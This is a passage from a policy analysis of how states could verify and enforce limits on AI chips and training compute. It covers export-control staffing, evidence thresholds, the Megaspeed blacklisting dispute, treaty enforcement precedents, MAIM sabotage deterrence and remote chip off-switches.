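BIS's budget rose 23% to about $235 million for 2026. That is less than 15 cents for every $100 Nvidia earned from compute in its financial year to January 2026. This ratio understates BIS's resources for policing chip exports, because many of those chips stayed in the United States and needed no export licence, but it also overstates them, because BIS has to police machine tools, aircraft parts and thousands of other products too. Megaspeed alone imported hardware worth about twenty times BIS's annual budget.

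The shortage is worse for site visits. In mid-2025, BIS had one officer for South-East Asia and Australasia. At one site a week, that officer would have needed more than two years to visit each of Malaysia's 117 projects once, with no time left for Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia. IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act* describes both BIS and the industry as "largely in the dark" about when and where diversion happens.

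BIS is short of people and information, much as Malaysia is, but it has the power to stop a company anywhere from buying American chips, and the threat alone can end that company's bank loans. A small state with the same number of officers couldn't do this. BIS would probably gain more from a few dozen extra inspectors than from further legal authority, whereas extra inspectors would be of limited use to Malaysia or Australia without a right to see the records.

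### Would pooling help?

The cheapest remedy is to combine records that already exist. Nvidia and the server makers know which serial numbers they sold, Singapore knows what its companies declared, and Malaysia can record what arrived and what left. Suppose a supplier sold 917 servers for delivery to Malaysia and inspectors there found only 600. The three governments would know that 317 were missing and which buyer to ask, without first having to prove that the servers were in China. No government can make this comparison alone, and it requires serial numbers, which the monthly reports to BIS don't have to include.

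Pooled satellite data would help Australia or Canada monitor large projects abroad, and Epoch AI's public list of sites already gives every government a basic version for free. Pooled data would be of little help to Malaysia, which already knows where its data centres are but needs to know who is using them.

*Shared inspectors* could spread the cost of expertise. Canada, Australia and Singapore all signed the New York declaration in September 2026, under which states would consider creating an international AI institution. If twenty signatories each paid what Canada spends on its institute, that would provide about C$200 million a year, more than one and a half times the budget of Britain's institute. The new body could afford good engineers, though not at the salaries the leading developers pay. But neither the United States nor China signed, and inspectors can enter only the countries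 that let them in. A body of smaller states could check its own members' data centres, including many of those in South-East Asia if the hosts joined, but it would still need OpenAI's agreement to see the company's logs.

Smaller states could get around this by making access a condition of market entry, as the European Union partly does, but this depends heavily on the size of the market. Suppose admitting a country's evaluators costs a developer $10 million a year in staff time and delays. If the developer makes only $4 million a year in profit there, it will leave. If five such countries demanded the same tests and accepted one another's results, the developer would make $20 million across them for the same $10 million cost, and would probably stay. The five would be hard to keep together, because any one of them could drop the requirement to attract developers. The condition also works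 badly for models that a developer uses only internally.

Singapore is negotiating for *help from a larger state*. Wong wants a mechanism through which "America can do its own enforcement". Singapore would get American expertise without adopting American law, and BIS could inspect companies on site. But BIS would choose which companies to visit and decide what to tell Singapore afterwards. Singapore learned of BIS's interest in Megaspeed only when American officers came to inspect the company. Canada faces a similar drawback when it receives British intelligence, because countries that receive intelligence normally can't publish it or pass it on without the sender's consent.

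A host could reduce this dependence by insisting on joint visits, with its own officials present and both sides keeping a copy of the serial numbers and records. If the United States later accused a Singaporean company, Singapore could check the accusation against its own copy. The United States might well accept these terms, because it needs the host's permission to visit. Australia would find it much harder to get the same terms from a developer in San Francisco, because the developer doesn't need to let Australian officials in.

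## What can be done once a violation is suspected or proved?

A power reading, a customs record or an informant's report rarely proves a violation, so a government usually has to decide how to respond to evidence that may have an innocent explanation.

### How much does one sign prove?

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a state is breaking an agreement. Inspectors then notice a sign, such as unexplained power use, that appears in 80% of violations and 10% of innocent cases. Out of 1,000 cases with the same 5% chance, 50 would be violations and 950 would be innocent. The sign would appear in 40 of the violations and 95 of the innocent cases, so the chance that the state is breaking the agreement is now 40 in 135, or about 30%.

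A second, independent sign of the same quality raises the chance to about 77%, and a third to 96%. But if a customs officer and a journalist both rely on the same informant, the second report leaves the chance at 30%.

The result also depends heavily on the starting point:

| Chance before any sign | After one sign | After two independent signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 39% |
| 5% | 30% | 77% |
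| 20% | 67% | 94% |

An ally of the suspect might initially put the chance of guilt at 1%, and a rival might put it at 20%. After seeing the same two signs, the ally would still think the suspect was probably innocent, while the rival would be nearly certain of its guilt, even though both had calculated correctly.

### When is the evidence strong enough?

Even governments that agree on the probability may disagree about when to act, because they fear different mistakes. Acting makes sense when

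probability of a violation > cost of acting wrongly ÷ (cost of acting wrongly + gain from stopping a real violation)

Suppose a government values stopping a violation at 10 units. If a mistaken letter of complaint does 0.1 units of harm, a 1% suspicion is enough to send one. Sanctions require 50% if mistaken sanctions do 10 units of harm, and an air strike requires 90% if a mistaken strike does 90 units. At 77%, this government would impose sanctions but not launch an air strike. Another government might fear that the training run could end in human extinction, and value stopping it at 90 units. Its threshold for an air strike would be 50%, so it would attack on the same evidence.

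Baker and colleagues suggest five responses to ambiguous findings, each more severe than the last. The checker can:

1. ask for clarification, preferably through a permanent commission of experts from both sides;
2. investigate the suspicious site or staff more intensively;
3. use methods too intrusive for routine checks, such as reading the developer's code;
4. demand that some or all of the state's AI data centres shut down during the investigation;
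5. impose part of a penalty, or impose the whole penalty with some probability.

The list does not specify how much evidence each step requires, so two governments could accept all of it and still disagree over which step to take.

The fourth step is expensive. At a rental price of $2 an hour for each H100, shutting down 30,000 chips for two weeks would cost about $20 million, and shutting down Colossus 2 for the same period would cost about $740 million. If the evidence indicated only a 30% chance of a violation, the owner would probably be innocent and would want to know who would compensate it.

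Partial penalties are meant to deter small, ambiguous violations, which a state could commit repeatedly if it expected no consequences below 90% certainty. Suppose the full penalty is $100 million, and a state is charged $30 million whenever a sign justifies a 30% suspicion that it cheated. If the sign appears in 80% of violations and 10% of cases where there was no violation, a violator would pay $24 million on average and an innocent state would pay $3 million. That may deter cheating, but few governments would sign a treaty that fined them for things they probably hadn't done.

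The War on the Rocks essay on AI verification proposes that states agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be. States could leave less to dispute later by also agreeing on what evidence would trigger a response. For example, the treaty could require an inspection if more than 6% of a site's chip-hours were unexplained, regardless of what anyone thought of the owner.

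### From a letter to an air strike

| Response | Who can impose it | On whom | Main cost to the enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for explanation | Any party, or a treaty body | A state or company | Warns a violator to hide the evidence |
| Further inspection | A treaty body or officials, with the host's consent | A declared or suspected site | Staff, time, and demands for equal access in return |
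| Publicity | Anyone with evidence | Anyone | May expose sources; embarrassing if wrong |
| Fines and prosecution | A government with jurisdiction | Companies and people, rarely states | Years of work; secret evidence may come out in court |
| Loss of chip supply | Sellers; the US and other supplier states | Companies or whole countries | Lost sales; buyers turn to other suppliers |
| Trade sanctions | Any state, or the UN Security Council | States, companies, officials | Lost trade and retaliation |
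| Sabotage or force | States with the means | Data centres, power supplies, chip factories | Deaths, retaliation, possibly war |

Asking for an explanation takes little effort and may be enough to resolve an honest mistake. A further inspection takes time and may expose secrets. When the IAEA's findings are unclear, it sometimes recounts all the nuclear material at a site, a process it describes as slow and expensive.

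Publicizing a violation can work where officials have no legal power, but a government that publishes an intercepted message may lose the source it came from. Fines and prison work on people and companies, as the EU's powers over AI developers and the American smuggling cases illustrate. But a court can't imprison a state, and an engineer who follows her government's orders is unlikely to face trial at home.

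A seller can stop supplying chips to a suspected violator on much less evidence than a conviction requires. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) warns companies that a seller can cut them off before any government puts them on a restricted list, as Nvidia says it did with Megaspeed. But this doesn't disable the chips a violator already has, and it would have little effect on a country that made enough of its own.

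Sanctions between large economies hurt both sides. In October 2025, soon after the United States extended its blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies, China announced strict export controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need. Within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year.

Military force can end the monitoring. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could then no longer verify the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

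### Why Megaspeed stayed off the Entity List

The US government had suspected Megaspeed since 2024 and could have acted alone to put the company on its trade blacklist, but it did not do so until 23 November 2026.

White House and intelligence officials had been pressing Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to act on Megaspeed since the autumn of 2025, according to an Axios investigation relayed in IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer*. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, reportedly sent Lutnick a memorandum on the company in May 2026. People familiar with the discussions said Lutnick resisted because listing the company could worsen trade tensions with China. Sources cited by Caputo and Curi (2026) in *Scoop* said President Trump had approved action three times.

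On 13 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the dispute public, telling CNBC that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had favoured listing Megaspeed for months, but that "Commerce has the pen" (The Straits Times, *Bessent blames US Commerce Dept over lack of export controls*). He added that the government already had all the authority it needed.

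The Commerce Department disputes part of this account. Axios also reported that Bessent confronted Lutnick in the White House Situation Room on 5 November, but a Commerce spokesperson said the two men "had no such conversation". In a joint statement published by the Department of Justice (2026), the two departments said they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting. They credited Commerce with starting the investigation and said the Justice Department had taken the lead after the June 2025 check. They also claimed that Commerce's penalties in export cases had risen eighteenfold since the Biden administration.

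The statement is a reasonable answer to the charge that Commerce ignored Megaspeed, but it doesn't mention the Entity List. Investigators sometimes delay a public listing to avoid alerting a suspect, but that can't explain much here, since officials had already interviewed Alice Huang in person and the New York Times had published its allegations in October 2025.

Trump offered a different defence, saying Lutnick "might have delayed" the listing because otherwise "you could have a blow-up with China", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row*. His explanation fits the wider record better than weak evidence against one company does. Commerce had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade, and had held off listing over 100 other companies flagged as security risks, according to The Business Times'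 *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China*.

A listing doesn't require proof either. Eastland and Diaz reported in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that the eventual notice cited a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the notice contains no claim that any diversion took place. Megaspeed and Alibaba, which had a subsidiary on the same list, both deny wrongdoing.

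A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who goes on the list. Its rules call for a majority vote, so the support Bessent described should have been enough if the Treasury took part. But Commerce chairs the committee and issues its decisions, and there seems to be no public record of an earlier vote on Megaspeed.

The listing came ten days after Bessent's interview. By then, reports about a relationship between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang had made Megaspeed a national scandal, and a year of private warnings had achieved less than this publicity. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, said Commerce still needed to explain the delay, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Lutnick agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December and then withdrew. After the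 committee's Republican chairman threatened to compel him, a White House official said Lutnick would accept a new date, according to *US Commerce Secy Howard Lutnick will testify on NVIDIA exports* (2026).

It isn't certain how much the listing adds. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, objects that Commerce left out a designation that would extend the ban to foreign-made goods, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. But according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they come from. Megaspeed would have needed a licence for those chips under the November rule anyway, but officials will now refuse it by default.

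### Violators with powerful friends

Megaspeed is a company in a small country. Enforcement has been harder still against states that a great power wanted to protect.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but its forces kept using chlorine and sarin. Investigators from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) blamed Syrian forces for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate later that year.

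Other OPCW members did what they could without the Security Council. In 2018 they voted to let the OPCW itself name those responsible for chemical attacks, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base days after the Khan Shaykhun attack, and struck again with Britain and France a year later. The world knew who had used the weapons, but losing its voting rights at the OPCW was a trivial penalty for Syria's killing of people with sarin.

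The nuclear record is more mixed. In 2011 the IAEA's board found that Syria had secretly built a reactor, which Israel had bombed four years earlier. The board referred the case to the Security Council despite Russian and Chinese opposition, and the Council did nothing. But Russia and China voted for sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010, and those sanctions helped bring about the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme.

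In 1993 the IAEA found North Korea in breach of its obligations. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions only after the test, with Chinese support, and Scher and colleagues concede that these didn't stop the programme. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

In these cases the protector rarely stopped inspectors from establishing what had happened, but it blocked or weakened the penalty unless it feared the weapons itself. China and the United States might therefore help to punish a third country for a dangerous AI project. But they are also the most likely to violate a limit on compute, and each can veto any Security Council measure against itself.

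### The procedure in MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out a faster procedure in their draft treaty. It would work as follows:

1. A state with a concern notifies the suspected state, the head of the treaty's technical body and an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China.
2. The suspect acknowledges the complaint within 36 hours and explains itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten.
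3. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the other state, the Council can commission technical work or call for a challenge inspection. The suspect must then admit inspectors within 24 hours.
4. If the Council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

Inspectors could therefore arrive about six days after the first complaint, if the Council decided immediately. That is soon enough to interrupt a hidden cluster of 320 H100s, which needs 90 days to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. But Colossus 2 could reach that limit in under 40 minutes, long before inspectors arrived.

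A bigger weakness is that a challenge inspection needs the Council's consensus, so the United States could block an inspection in Nevada and China could block one in Sichuan.

The draft gets around this by letting any member act alone. A member may sabotage a project by hacking, seize its chips or bomb its data centre if there is "credible evidence" that someone is building superintelligence in breach of the treaty. It must first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, except in emergencies. It must also publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the threat as a pretext for seizing territory or overthrowing a government. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

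Scher and colleagues argue that states would use force in such a case whatever the treaty said, so it is better to make the threat clear and put limits on it. The argument is plausible for a small rogue project, but it is much harder to believe that China would see an American strike on one of its data centres as unprovocative because of a clause it signed years before. States outside the treaty could also be attacked, though they have agreed to nothing. The draft invokes the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but that right applies to an armed attack, and training a model isn't one on any ordinary reading.

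A state can leave the agreement with a year's notice, but it must first remove or disable its large chip clusters. Even after leaving, it can face attack if it pursues superintelligence.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists would rely on the threat of sabotage, without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, under which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

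Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state falling behind has reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence, because the rival may use it to dominate everyone or may lose control of it and harm everyone. The state could first spy on the project and covertly interfere with training, then openly attack power supplies or computer systems, and finally bomb data centres. Knowing this, the leader should hold back. They think this already describes the relationship between the great powers, and want governments to make it more stable by stating clearly what would provoke each response, building data centres away from cities and allowing some inspection.

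In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND argue that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) differs from nuclear deterrence because it requires an attack to prevent a rival from developing something, rather than threatening retaliation for an attack. They also doubt that sabotage would reliably work. A developer can restart a training run from its latest checkpoint, so a cyberattack that leaves the chips intact may delay the run by only days or weeks.

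Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that states can't see a rival's progress well enough. They might miss a breakthrough that used little compute, or attack a harmless project. In the earlier example, a government that struck whenever it was 77% certain would hit an innocent target nearly a quarter of the time. Nuclear deterrence has had false alarms too, but missiles are much easier to recognise than a dangerous training run.

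Covert sabotage is also hard to use as a deterrent. Large training runs break down constantly. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3. Sabotage could pass for one of these failures, but a developer that blames a faulty chip has no reason to be deterred. To deter the developer, the saboteur has to reveal itself and risk retaliation.

The threat might still make leaders more cautious and more willing to accept inspections, which would show a nervous rival that there was nothing to attack. MAIM seems more useful as a reason to negotiate than as a substitute for an agreement.

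### Rewards for complying

Rewards can partly replace penalties, and withholding a reward doesn't require proof of guilt. In the MIRI draft, the reward is permission to keep using AI chips under supervision, much as states without nuclear weapons may run reactors if they admit IAEA inspectors. Another precedent is a centre established in 1994 that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research, giving them less reason to work for someone else's weapons programme.

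The obvious reward for accepting checks on AI chips is access to the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that if suppliers could verify how exported chips were used, governments could replace some bans on whole countries with checks on particular uses. A Malaysian data centre that accepted meters and random inspections might then receive chips without waiting for a licence. Honest operators would gain sales, and an operator that refused the checks would miss out on this easier access even if nobody could prove why it refused.

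Rewards fail when the other side doesn't believe they will last. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea fuel oil and two reactors in exchange for freezing its plutonium production. The freeze held for about eight years, but the reactors fell far behind schedule and North Korea secretly began to enrich uranium. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. A government that was offered chips in return for inspections would have to consider whether the next American president would cancel the deal.

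### Who should hold the off-switch?

A remote off-switch would allow enforcement within weeks, without military strikes on data centres or trade sanctions by many countries. Chips could require a new digital licence every few weeks, and a violator's chips would stop working when their licence expired.

Whoever controls the switch can also use it for purposes other than enforcement. If the United States alone controlled it, a president could threaten to shut down another country's hospitals, banks and military systems during a tariff dispute. Anyone who stole the key could do the same, and a shutdown triggered by a false alarm could cause more damage than the suspected violation. These risks would give buyers a strong reason to choose chips from another supplier. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

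Scher and colleagues mention two options for states worried about withdrawal, though neither is in their draft agreement. In the first, the United States and China would each install switches that could permanently disable the other's data centres. This is more equal than a single switch, but in a crisis each might rush to use its switch first. In the second, every new chip would need continuing approval from several parties.

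If chips need every party's approval to keep running, any one party can shut them down by refusing, but if a shutdown needs unanimous approval, the violator can veto its own punishment. Two countries can't solve this problem by themselves. With a third keyholder and a rule that any two can act, neither the United States nor China could, acting alone, switch off the other's chips or prevent its own from being switched off. But both would have to trust the third party with a deciding vote over much of their computing power, and it's hard to think of a country or institution that both would accept.
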